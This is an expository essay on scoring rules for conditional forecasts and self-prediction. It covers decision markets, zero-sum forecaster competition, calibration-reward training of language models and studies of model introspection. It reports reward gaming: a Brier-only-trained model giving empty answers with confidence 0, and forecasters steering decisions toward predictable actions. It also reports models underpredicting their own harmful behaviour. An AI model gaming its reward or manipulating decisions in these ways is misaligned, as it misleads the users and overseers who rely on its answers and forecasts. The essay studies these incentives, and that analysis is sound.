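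In a market, an expert can have a different motive for steering the decision, which is to profit from correcting the market's largest error. Robin Hanson proposed decision markets in 1999, with one prediction market for each action and bets cancelled for actions that aren't taken. Each expert earns the improvement in score over the previous forecast. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) considers a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The market gives solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last expert to trade agrees about wind but thinks the chance for solar is only 1/3. If the expert says so, the company invests in wind, and the expert earns nothing because the wind forecast hasn't changed. If the expert also claims that wind can't make a profit, the company invests in solar, which the expert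 believes is the worse project, and the expert expects to earn 2/9 of a point for correcting the solar forecast.

In these examples, the forecaster lies only about the action that isn't taken, but Boeken and colleagues show that lying about the action that is taken can also raise the expected score. Suppose the decision maker takes action A unless the forecast for action B is at least 0.2. Success has probability 0.5 under A and 0.1 under B. An honest forecaster is scored on A and expects −0.25. One who reports 0.2 for B is scored on B and expects −0.10, of which −0.09 comes from the uncertainty and −0.01 from the error.

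Their impossibility theorem generalizes this to scores that depend only on the outcome and the forecast for the action taken. Suppose that under such a score, a slightly wrong forecast of one distribution has a higher expected score than a correct forecast of another, as the numbers above show for the Brier score. Then for some way of turning forecasts into actions, the best-scoring report is wrong about the action taken, even though each conditional forecast has a fixed target. The theorem holds whether the decision maker chooses deterministically or gives every action some chance. To avoid this result, the buyer must restrict how forecasts lead to actions or let the score depend on something besides the outcome and the forecast for the action taken.

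(Divergence scoring takes the second route, but for a conditional forecast, the estimate for the Brier score requires at least two observed outcomes under every action.)

### Randomizing the decision

The lie about the first action was safe because the forecaster knew that nobody would test it. A decision maker could give every action some chance of being chosen and score the forecast for the chosen one, but that alone doesn't remove the incentive to lie. If the action with the higher forecast has a 95 per cent chance of being chosen, the lie in the first example still raises the expected Brier score from about −0.25 to −0.20.

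In 2011, Chen, Kash and colleagues showed in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* how to correct this. The buyer divides the score by the probability d(a) with which the decision maker took action a. The forecaster's expected score is then

Σ d(a) · [S(pₐ, qₐ)/d(a)] = Σ S(pₐ, qₐ),

where pₐ is the report for action a, qₐ is the true probability and S is any strictly proper score. The probabilities of the actions cancel. The forecaster expects the same as if the decision maker had tried every action and scored every forecast, so each report should be honest. In the example, an honest forecaster expects −0.25 − 0.19 = −0.44, and reporting 0.2 for the first action lowers this by 0.09.

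This honesty requires the decision maker to sometimes take the worse action. With a 95 per cent chance of taking the better one, the probability of success falls only from 0.5 to 0.4875, but the loss would be large if the other action were a dangerous operation. No scoring formula can avoid this, because Chen and colleagues prove that strict incentives for honesty about all the actions require every action to have some chance of being taken. If an action has no chance, two experts who disagree only about that action expect the same payment from any given report, so the payments can't make each of them strictly prefer to report their own opinion.

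Lowering the chance of a bad action makes the payments more extreme. At a probability of 5 per cent, the buyer multiplies every score by 20, and as the probability approaches zero, the buyer's largest possible payment grows without limit. Chen and colleagues therefore start from the buyer's budget. They divide the largest unweighted payment for each action by the budget to get the smallest chance that action can have, then give the remaining probability to the most attractive action. If the largest payment is $1,000 for each action and the budget is $20,000, every action needs a chance of at least 5 per cent. The buyer can then take the best action 95 per cent of the time if there are two actions, but only 55 per cent of the time if there are ten.

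Experts must also believe that the decision maker will sometimes choose the option that looks worse. Chen and colleagues imagine a manager who uses a decision market to choose between two software developers, and they admit that nobody would believe a promise to hire the slower one occasionally. An expert who doubts the promise again has the incentives it was meant to remove. Hudson adds that people may not know the exact probabilities with which they choose, and that an AI system would need an enormous amount of training data to learn from actions that almost never happen.

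*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) suggests instead asking for forecasts of an observable proxy for each action's consequences. For instance, the manager could ask how an outside reviewer will later rate each developer. The reviewer can rate both, so the manager can score both forecasts and still always hire the developer with the higher forecast rating. The forecasts are useful only to the extent that the ratings reflect how well each developer would do the job.

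### Paying with a share of the result

A buyer can also align the forecaster's interests with the decision maker's. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study an expert who recommends an action and predicts its outcome, and whose recommendation the decision maker always follows. If the expert receives a fixed share of the decision maker's utility, the recommendation that is best for the decision maker is also best for the expert. With a utility of 1 for success and 0 for failure, recommending the second action would halve the expert's expected pay.

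A fixed share doesn't give the expert any reason to say how good the action is. To find that out, the buyer can sell shares at a rising price. Each share pays $1 per unit of utility, and an expert who already has m shares pays m dollars per share for the next small fraction of one. The expert keeps buying until the price reaches the expected utility, so the number of shares purchased reveals that expectation. Reporting an expected utility of μ amounts to buying μ shares, and if the utility turns out to be u, the expert earns

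μu − μ²/2.

An honest expert expects a score of μ²/2, which is 0.125 for the first action and about 0.03 for the second. For a project that either succeeds or fails, this rule is half of the Brier score with a one-point bonus for success. The same kind of bonus could tempt a newspaper to cause a bank run, but here it gives the forecaster a reason to prefer the action more likely to succeed. Othman and Sandholm's result doesn't exclude this rule because the rule treats success and failure differently.

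Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a rule that always supports the best recommendation can elicit almost nothing about the outcome except expected utility. It cannot also give the expert a strict reason to be honest about the probability of a particular outcome, for example, or the variance of the utility. Suppose two actions were equally good, but the expert expected to earn slightly more from recommending the first because its outcome was easier to predict. If the second became very slightly better, the expert would still recommend the first. The effect can be large when the expert is rewarded only for accuracy. In one of their examples, the best action makes several outcomes, for example four, equally likely, while a worse action leads to a bad outcome for certain. With four outcomes, their version of the Brier score gives an honest expert an expected score of 1/4 for the best action and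 1 for the worse one.

Boeken and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the expected utilities of any two actions differ by more than a known amount Δ. The buyer can then pay the utility plus Δ times a strictly proper score, with utility and score both scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The added term is too small to change which action the forecaster prefers, but it still gives the forecaster a reason to be honest about that action.

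Suppose a risky action is worth 1 or 0 with equal probability, and a safe one is certainly worth 0.45. If the score is 1 minus the squared error, an honest forecaster expects a score of 0.75 when the risky action is taken and 1 when the safe one is.

| Weight on the score | Expected pay, risky action | Expected pay, safe action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.45 |
| 0.04 | 0.53 | 0.49 |

With the full weight, the forecaster steers the decision maker towards the safe action. A weight of 0.04, which is below the gap of 0.05, avoids this. But the forecaster then loses only 0.0004 by misreporting the probability by 0.1, and so has little reason to research carefully.

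Hudson's main objection to utility-based scores is that people find it difficult to specify what they value. The method also fails if the outcome changes the decision maker's values or their ability to report them honestly. An AI system rewarded for its user's reported satisfaction might recommend actions that alter the user. The first part of the objection is weaker than it looks, because the decision maker only has to value the one outcome that occurs, not write down a complete utility function in advance. That could well be easier than comparing whole probability distributions before acting, as conditional forecasts require. The second part seems more serious, since the decision maker values the outcome after the action has had its effects.

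### Setting forecasters against each other

Hudson's own proposal uses at least two forecasters and keeps the scoring rule symmetric. Each forecaster's reward is a strictly proper score for the action taken, minus the average score of the others. The rewards always add up to zero. If a forecaster steers the decision maker towards a more predictable action, everyone's score rises, and the gain cancels out in the subtraction.

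The decision maker also needs a rule for disagreements. Under Hudson's "optimistic-max" rule, they believe the most favorable forecast for each action and then take the action that looks best. Here is Othman and Sandholm's example with two forecasters, who both report 0.25 for the second action:

| Reports for the first action | Action taken | Expected payments |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | First | 0 and 0 |
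| 0.2 and 0.5 | First | −0.09 and +0.09 |
| 0.2 and 0.2 | Second | 0 and 0 |

A forecaster who lies alone loses 0.09 to the honest one. If both lie, the decision maker takes the second action, but either forecaster could then gain 0.09 by switching to the truth. Optimism makes this possible, because one honest report is enough to get an action chosen even when everyone else has disparaged it. A forecaster who exaggerated by reporting 0.6 for the second action would get it chosen, but would lose about 0.12 to a rival who reported 0.25.

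Hudson proves that this holds generally. With two or more forecasters, honesty by everyone is an equilibrium, and in every equilibrium the decision maker takes the best action and all the forecasters are honest about it. The decision maker doesn't have to randomize, and doesn't have to put a value on the result. Hudson also proves a converse: any symmetric combination of scoring rule and decision rule with these properties must be zero-sum. He concludes that training is unlikely to produce such incentives by accident. (Utility-based scores are outside this result because they aren't symmetric.)

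Averaging the forecasts also works for two forecasters if the decision maker maximizes expected utility. With three or more, a single honest forecaster may be unable to outweigh the rest, so the proof has to assume that groups of forecasters can change their reports together.

The method can handle long lists of actions, such as the professor's options for lunch. The decision maker divides the list in half, asks for forecasts about each half, keeps the half with the better forecast and repeats. Choosing among a thousand meals takes about ten rounds.

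Forecasts for the other actions may still be false. In the example, a forecaster could give the second action zero chance of success and lose nothing. A rival could expose this only by forecasting a probability above 0.5, so that the action is chosen, but such a forecast is further from the true 0.25 than zero is. Under the logarithmic score, the rival would still gain by doing so, since a report of zero risks an infinite penalty. To get more information, Hudson suggests that the decision maker either deliberately take an action the forecasters disagree about or randomize among the actions they would be willing to take. The first method makes honesty about every action strictly best, but a tiny error by one forecaster can then lead to a terrible choice. Randomizing is safer, because it gives forecasters a strict incentive to be honest about the acceptable actions and, unlike the method of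 Chen and colleagues, never requires taking a disastrous one.

### What if the forecasters know different things?

The theorems assume that all the forecasters know the true probabilities, and a small change to the example shows why this matters. Suppose both forecasters know that the first action succeeds with probability 0.6. One also knows that the second succeeds with probability 0.5, while the other believes and reports 0.2. If the better-informed forecaster is honest, the decision maker takes the first action and both forecasters score zero. By reporting 0.61 for the second action, the better-informed forecaster gets it chosen and expects to gain 0.3² − 0.11², or about 0.08. As in the solar and wind problem, a forecaster wants the decision maker to take the action on which it has the greatest advantage over its rivals.

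Two forecasters with different information could divide the work instead. The first recommends an action and receives a share of the resulting utility. The second then predicts the outcome of that action and is scored with a proper scoring rule. Since the second has no influence on the recommendation, each has a reason to be honest, whatever the other knows. But the buyer must again value the result, which Hudson's method was meant to avoid.

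Hudson tested zero-sum training in a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities, and a simulated decision maker with random preferences chose actions using a model's forecasts. Hudson compared training that deliberately rewarded the model for influencing the choice with two zero-sum versions. In one, the model competed against an identical copy of itself. In the other, it competed against a second forecast that it made with different parts of its network randomly switched off, so that the two forecasts disagreed.

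Without competition, the model became the most accurate about the actions taken, but its accuracy across all actions improved early and then fell sharply. The decision maker's utility stopped rising when that accuracy fell. Under both zero-sum versions, accuracy and utility kept improving. In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to manipulate the choice. Competition against an identical copy reduced the manipulation about as well as training that ignored the forecast's influence. Competition between differing forecasts reduced it faster and further, perhaps because it led the decision maker to try more actions.

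Hudson takes the second version as evidence that forecasters stay honest even when they disagree. This evidence is limited because both forecasts came from one model trained on the same data, and neither had a lasting advantage on a particular action, unlike in the example above. The simulated decision maker also chose at random, with better-looking actions more likely, so the experiments don't test the theorem's most striking claim, that honest forecasts are possible when the decision maker always takes the action that looks best.

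## How should an agent be scored on predictions about itself?

In Hudson's simulation, a model forecast the results of someone else's decisions. In other cases, the forecaster also makes the decision. A builder might estimate his chance of finishing a job by Friday, or a language model might answer a question and say how likely its answer is to be right. In such cases, the agent has at least some control over the event that determines its score.

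### Three ways to link a forecast to an act

Suppose a builder announces on Monday a probability p that he will finish by Friday, and a client pays him according to the Brier score. (This assumes that he can have a credence about his own conduct, which Levi and Spohn deny for choices he is still making.) Three things could connect his forecast to the outcome:

- He reads the forecast and responds to it. For example, he pins it to the wall, and a high number encourages him to work harder.
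- He chooses his act with the score in mind. He plans to announce 0 and then stay at home.
- The forecast and the act have a common source. He forgets the forecast as soon as he has made it and never thinks about the score, but conscientious builders tend both to give high forecasts and to finish on time.

If the builder responds to his forecast, the outcome is neither causally nor evidentially independent of it, as with the newspaper that forecasts a bank run. If his chance of finishing is 0.49 + 0.3p, as in the election example, the only correct forecast is 0.70, but a forecast of 0.85 has the best expected score.

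If the builder plans his act around the score, the forecast itself may have no effect on the job. Suppose he plans to announce 0 and stay at home. He would still stay at home if a clerk secretly wrote down 0.9 instead. But his option is now a plan that includes both the forecast and the act, and the plan affects whether he finishes. Both kinds of independence fail again, this time because of the act. He can get a perfect score by announcing 0 and staying at home, or by announcing 1 and making sure to finish.

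When the forecast and the outcome have a common source, only evidential independence fails. Nothing he announces would change whether he finishes, but a high forecast is evidence that he is conscientious. This is like Greaves's Arrogance case with the correlation reversed. Suppose the probability that he finishes, given that he announces p, is 0.49 + 0.3p. The evidential theory again recommends announcing 0.85. The causal theory holds his present credence fixed and recommends announcing that credence. If he keeps revising his credence as he learns what he is about to announce, he settles at 0.70.

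All three connections can occur in language models. A model that writes a forecast and then acts in the same conversation can read the forecast when it acts. A training method that scores the forecast and the act together can lead the model to choose acts that raise the score. When a model forecasts in one conversation and acts in another, it can't see the forecast, but the same network still produces both.

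### An answer and a confidence

Suppose an agent answers a question and then reports the probability that its answer is right. Once it has answered, the report doesn't affect whether the answer is right, so under any strictly proper score the agent expects to do best by reporting its actual credence. But the agent also chooses the answer, and some answers are more likely to be right than others.

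Let p be the chance that the agent's answer is right. If the agent reports p honestly, its expected Brier score is −p(1 − p), which is −0.25 when p = 0.5. The agent could instead give an answer it knows is wrong and report a confidence of 0, which scores 0. This is better than the expected score of any attempt whose success is uncertain. Othman and Sandholm's forecaster had to lie to steer a decision maker towards a predictable project, but this agent can report its confidence honestly because it makes the decision itself.

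Adding a bonus b for a correct answer changes the expected reward to

bp − p(1 − p) = p² − (1 − b)p.

With a bonus of 1, this is p², which always favors the answer more likely to be right. At p = 0.5, the honest attempt is worth 0.25, and the deliberately wrong answer is still worth 0.

No smaller bonus works in every case. Take two answers with chances p and r of being right, where p is higher. The better answer's advantage in expected reward is

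(p − r)(p + r − 1 + b),

which is positive only if p + r is greater than 1 − b. When b is 1, this holds for any two answers with different chances. When b is 0.6, the agent prefers a certainly wrong answer to one with a 30 per cent chance of being right, because 0.3 is less than 0.4.

The same bonus isn't enough for the logarithmic score. The expected reward is then

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p),

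which is about −0.19 at p = 0.5, so the deliberately wrong answer wins. An honest attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of being right is above about 65 per cent. A larger bonus lowers this threshold but can't remove it. Even with a bonus of 5, the agent prefers to be deliberately wrong when its best answer has less than about a 1.8 per cent chance.

The difference between the two scores comes from the stake, G′(p), which is an honest agent's score for being right minus its score for being wrong. As p rises, the agent's expected reward rises at the rate b + G′(p). To keep this rate from being negative, the bonus b must be at least as large as the greatest amount by which the score for being wrong exceeds the score for being right. Under the Brier score, the stake is 2p − 1, which is lowest at p = 0, so the bonus must be at least one point. Under the logarithmic score, the stake is ln[p/(1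 − p)], which has no lower limit as p approaches 0, so no finite bonus is large enough.

With a bonus of 1, the Brier reward is twice Oesterheld and Conitzer's decision scoring rule. The answer corresponds to the recommended action, and the confidence to that action's reported expected utility.

Even with the bonus, the score rewards predictability to some extent. Suppose the agent must divide limited effort between two questions. If each answer has an even chance of being right, the expected reward is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50. If the chances are 0.7 and 0.2, the expected reward is higher, at 0.49 + 0.04 = 0.53, although the agent gets fewer answers right on average. With a bonus of 2, the even chances would give the higher expected reward.

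### Training language models with the combined reward

Developers often train language models to reason by rewarding correct answers and giving nothing for wrong ones. A lucky guess then gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and the training gives the model no incentive to express doubt. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) adds a Brier score term to the reward for correctness, a method it calls reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR).

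Their main theorem shows that the expected reward for any given answer is highest when the reported confidence equals the chance that the answer is right. It also shows that, among answers with honest confidences, the expected reward is highest for the answer most likely to be right. Their appendix generalizes this to other proper scores, provided the bonus meets the condition derived above. But the theorem describes only the best outputs, and training may not find them.

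Damani and colleagues tested the method by training Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They prompted it to write its reasoning, then an answer, then an analysis of possible errors in the answer, and finally a confidence between 0 and 1. Because the confidence comes last, it isn't part of the input when the model generates the answer. But the reward trains both the answer and the confidence, so training could still change the answers to improve the score.

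One set of experiments used 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset in which answering requires facts from two paragraphs. The researchers removed neither, one or both of these paragraphs, so that the questions would differ in how much uncertainty was appropriate. They then compared several rewards on the dataset's validation questions:

| Reward used in training | Correct answers | Calibration error | Brier loss | Discrimination |
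|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Correctness plus Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 |
| Correctness plus logarithmic | 59.5% | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.68 |
| Brier only | 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 | – |
| Brier only, not applied to reasoning and answer | 62.0% | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.53 |

To calculate calibration error, the researchers sort answers into ten groups by stated confidence and average the gaps between each group's confidence and its proportion of correct answers. Discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

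With the reward for correctness alone, the calibration error of 0.37 is what one would expect from a model that is right 63 per cent of the time and always reports complete certainty. Adding the Brier score nearly eliminated the error and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Low calibration error is not very impressive by itself, because a model that was right 62 per cent of the time and always reported 0.62 would have none. Its Brier loss would be about 0.24, not much worse than the 0.21 that Damani and colleagues achieved. So most of the improvement came from learning how often the model is right overall. The discrimination of 0.69 shows that the model also learned something about which answers were more likely to be wrong.

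The model trained on the Brier score alone had learned to answer 63 per cent of the questions correctly, but further training led it to give empty or trivial answers with confidence 0, as the calculation predicts. This didn't require planning, because these outputs received perfect scores and training reinforced them.

The last row of the table shows another way to prevent this collapse. Damani and colleagues used the Brier score to train only the analysis and the confidence, so the model gained nothing by changing its answers. Accuracy did not collapse, but the results are close to those of a model that always reports 0.62. They suggest that the starting model may have been hard to train further, or that learning to answer and learning to judge answers reinforce each other.

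The results for the logarithmic score are mixed. In a toy task, the model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five outcomes and had to predict the next draw. The prompt said that it could answer −1 with confidence 0 if it was really unsure. The model trained with the logarithmic score gave that answer almost every time and got nothing right, while the one trained with the Brier score got 34.4 per cent right. At that success rate, an honest attempt has an expected reward of about −0.30 with the logarithmic score and 0.12 with the Brier score. On HotpotQA, training with the logarithmic score did not make the model give up in this way. Damani and colleagues think the effect depends on the data and the size of the model. Another possible reason is that the toy prompt mentioned the safe wrong answer, whereas on HotpotQA the model would have had to discover one.

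On six other datasets, the correctness-plus-Brier model had an average calibration error of 0.21, which is still large but about half that of the original model (0.40) or the model trained on correctness alone (0.46). Its confidences were also often incoherent, adding up to more than 1 across incompatible answers to the same question.

Better scores could mean that the model became better at judging its answers, or that its answers became easier to judge. The combined reward favors both. The nearly unchanged accuracy rules out widespread deliberate errors, but not subtler changes. Damani and colleagues also trained a second model to judge the answers of the correctness-only model. On HotpotQA, it had a Brier loss of 0.22 and a discrimination of 0.66, so those answers were already almost as easy to judge as the ones trained with the combined reward. On math problems, the second model had a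 discrimination of 0.78, compared with 0.67 for the model that judged its own answers. The self-reports are useful and take less compute than running a second model, but there is little sign that they contain information an outsider couldn't get.

### Acts with no right answer

A bonus for correctness works because the trainer wants correct answers, but for many acts there is no comparable outcome to reward. Suppose an assistant must forecast, before it sees a customer's message, whether it will reply with a question, and that asking in 40 per cent of cases would be best for customers. An assistant that follows this policy and forecasts 0.4 has an expected Brier score of −0.24. It could score 0 by never asking and forecasting 0. A one-point bonus for asking would not solve this, because the assistant would then do best by asking every time.

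No other strictly proper score for a single outcome solves this. An honest agent's expected score is G(p), where p is now the probability with which it performs the act. Since G is strictly convex, it is highest at one end, so an agent that can freely choose p does best by making its behavior certain. The agent would be indifferent between policies only if G were constant, and then the rule would no longer be strictly proper.

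If the buyer can sample the agent's behavior repeatedly, the divergence scoring of Boeken and colleagues avoids the difficulty. Otherwise the buyer has to keep the score from influencing the act, for example by recording what the agent does before telling it about the forecast, or by training only the forecast, as in the last row of the table.

### Can a language model predict itself better than others can?

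If a model predicts its behavior in one conversation and acts in another, the prediction can be accurate only because the same network produces both. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether this gives a model an advantage over an outside observer in predicting its behavior. They asked models questions such as what the second character of their response would be if someone asked them to continue a list of animals. They then gave the model the list in a separate conversation, where it couldn't see its prediction, and compared its response with the prediction.

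Untrained models were poor at predicting their own behavior, so Binder and colleagues trained each one on about 30,000 facts about its behavior. They also trained a different model on the same facts about the first. On new kinds of tasks, Llama 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama correctly only 31.8 per cent of the time. GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4 per cent of the time, compared with 36.6 per cent when Llama predicted it. More training examples didn't close the gap. Researchers call a model's advantage in predicting itself privileged access.

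Training could have raised the self-prediction figures by making the models more predictable. To check this, Binder and colleagues resampled the test prompts so that behavior was equally varied before and after training, and the results held. This doesn't exclude every kind of simplification, because behavior can remain varied overall while becoming easier to predict from each prompt. They also argue, more convincingly, that simpler behavior should have helped the outside model as well, because that model learned from the target's behavior after the target's own training.

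In a further test, GPT-4o was trained on 1,000 examples of another model's behavior, without any predictions. Where this training changed GPT-4o's behavior, its predictions matched the new behavior 35.4 per cent of the time and the old behavior 21.7 per cent of the time. If it had only memorized facts about itself, its predictions should have matched the old behavior more often.

The advantage was limited to short responses. The models could not reliably predict the main character's name in a story or the sentiment of a film review they would write. Llama predicted whether it would change an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" with 74.5 per cent accuracy, but GPT-4o predicted this about Llama with 76.5 per cent accuracy. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts itself by internally working out its response and then extracting the second character of that text. That would explain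 the failures, since a model can't work out a whole story before writing its first word.

### What later experiments found

Several later papers question what this advantage shows. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) accept that simulating oneself would count as privileged access, but argue that introspection in the strong sense also requires the model to represent its own internal states as such. A buyer of forecasts needn't care about this distinction, because a simulated answer is as useful as an introspected one. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes work that raises an objection more important to the buyer, arguing that models are simply better at predicting models similar to themselves, and that each model is most similar to itself. If so, a close copy would predict a model as well as the model predicts itself, just as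 players in a Prisoner's Dilemma can predict each other if they think alike.

A model can also seem to know itself when its answers can be predicted from the wording of the question alone. In one type of experiment that Singh and colleagues re-examined, researchers derive a label from a model's internal activity while it reads a sentence, then show the model some labeled sentences and ask it to label new ones. Simple classifiers that had access only to the words did as well as the models. The model learns this task from examples in its prompt, so training can't have made it more predictable, and there is no later act for the prediction to influence.

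Singh and colleagues also describe a more favorable experiment from 2025, in which Plunkett and colleagues trained models to make choices using randomly generated weights for different features. The models could then report those weights accurately. The choices and reports were in separate contexts, so a model couldn't see its report when it chose. But the training deliberately gave the choices a simple structure, and Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that the models may also have stored a description of that structure.

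*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) avoids both influence and training by asking about something that has already happened. A model writes a sentence and then judges its own sampling temperature, which controls how random its word choices are. The experimenter has already set the temperature and the model has already written the sentence, so the judgment can't affect either. The design compares these judgments with judgments about other models' sentences. A survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), reports that models predict their own temperature no better than other models' temperatures.

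Two 2026 papers that use Binder and colleagues' comparison with an outside model disagree. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measures how much a model's explanations of its behavior help other models predict what it will do. The model's own explanations helped more than explanations from other models, even stronger ones. The other models make the predictions, so the model being predicted doesn't receive them, and the comparison doesn't involve training it to predict itself. Part of the advantage may come from reasoning that only the model itself had access to, but the advantage also appeared in Gemma 3 models, which don't produce separate reasoning.

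*Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two small models to judge claims about how their answers would change in counterfactual experiments. Training made them much more accurate on new claims, but each model was as accurate about the other as the other was about itself. The claims concern behavior in separate experiments, not what the model does after reading its own judgment. Training might have made that behavior more predictable, but this would have hidden a self-prediction advantage only if the behavior had become simple enough for the other model to predict equally well.

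### Self-knowledge or knowledge of AI assistants?

In *Strangers to Themselves*, the broadest of these tests, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked twelve model configurations, including frontier models, to predict how often they would behave in certain ways, such as lying under pressure or misusing a tool, across nine evaluations. They measured the behavior separately from the predictions, and most of the tests involved no additional training, so neither influence nor increased predictability can explain the results of those tests.

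Each prediction method's score was the correlation between its predictions and the measured rates across situations. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect linear match and 0 would mean none.

| Basis for the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's answer about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
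| The model's answer about capable AI agents in general, after seeing the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, after seeing the same questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behavior | 0.53 |

Asking a model about itself was no more informative than asking it about AI agents in general, and it introduced a bias. Models predicted lower rates of harmful behavior for themselves than for a generic agent. For example, Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never abandon a correct answer under pressure, whatever the subject. The average behavior of other models was a better predictor of when it did.

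Blandfort and Pawar note that a null result means little if all models behave alike, because a model then has little to know that is specific to itself. On questions of capability, only about 4 per cent of the variation they could reliably measure was specific to the model. On evaluations of whether agents follow policies, up to about 97 per cent was, so the failure there is more informative. That failure doesn't contradict Binder and colleagues' result, because working out a single short response is different from knowing how often one will do something across many situations.

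These findings suggest paying a model only for improving on a generic forecast. If the generic forecast is g, the buyer could subtract its Brier score from the model's. Since g doesn't depend on the model's report, honesty remains best when the behavior is fixed. But if the model can choose its behavior, an honest forecast of p now has an expected payment of

−p(1 − p) + (p − g)² + p(1 − p) = (p − g)².

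The model would then score highest by behaving as differently as possible from the generic forecast. If other models perform an act 20 per cent of the time, the model would score 0.64 by always performing it and 0.04 by never performing it. The method is therefore safe only when the score can't influence the model's behavior.

Blandfort and Pawar found that training a model on its own record can improve its predictions of the behavior covered by the training, but also changes that behavior, so the predictions partly describe how the model behaved before. The gains also didn't transfer broadly to other behaviors. The behavior can change even if the model never reads its predictions, because an update that improves them changes the same network that produces the behavior. A trainer could measure the new behavior and train again, but this repeated retraining, like the kind Perdomo and colleagues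 studied, may not converge.
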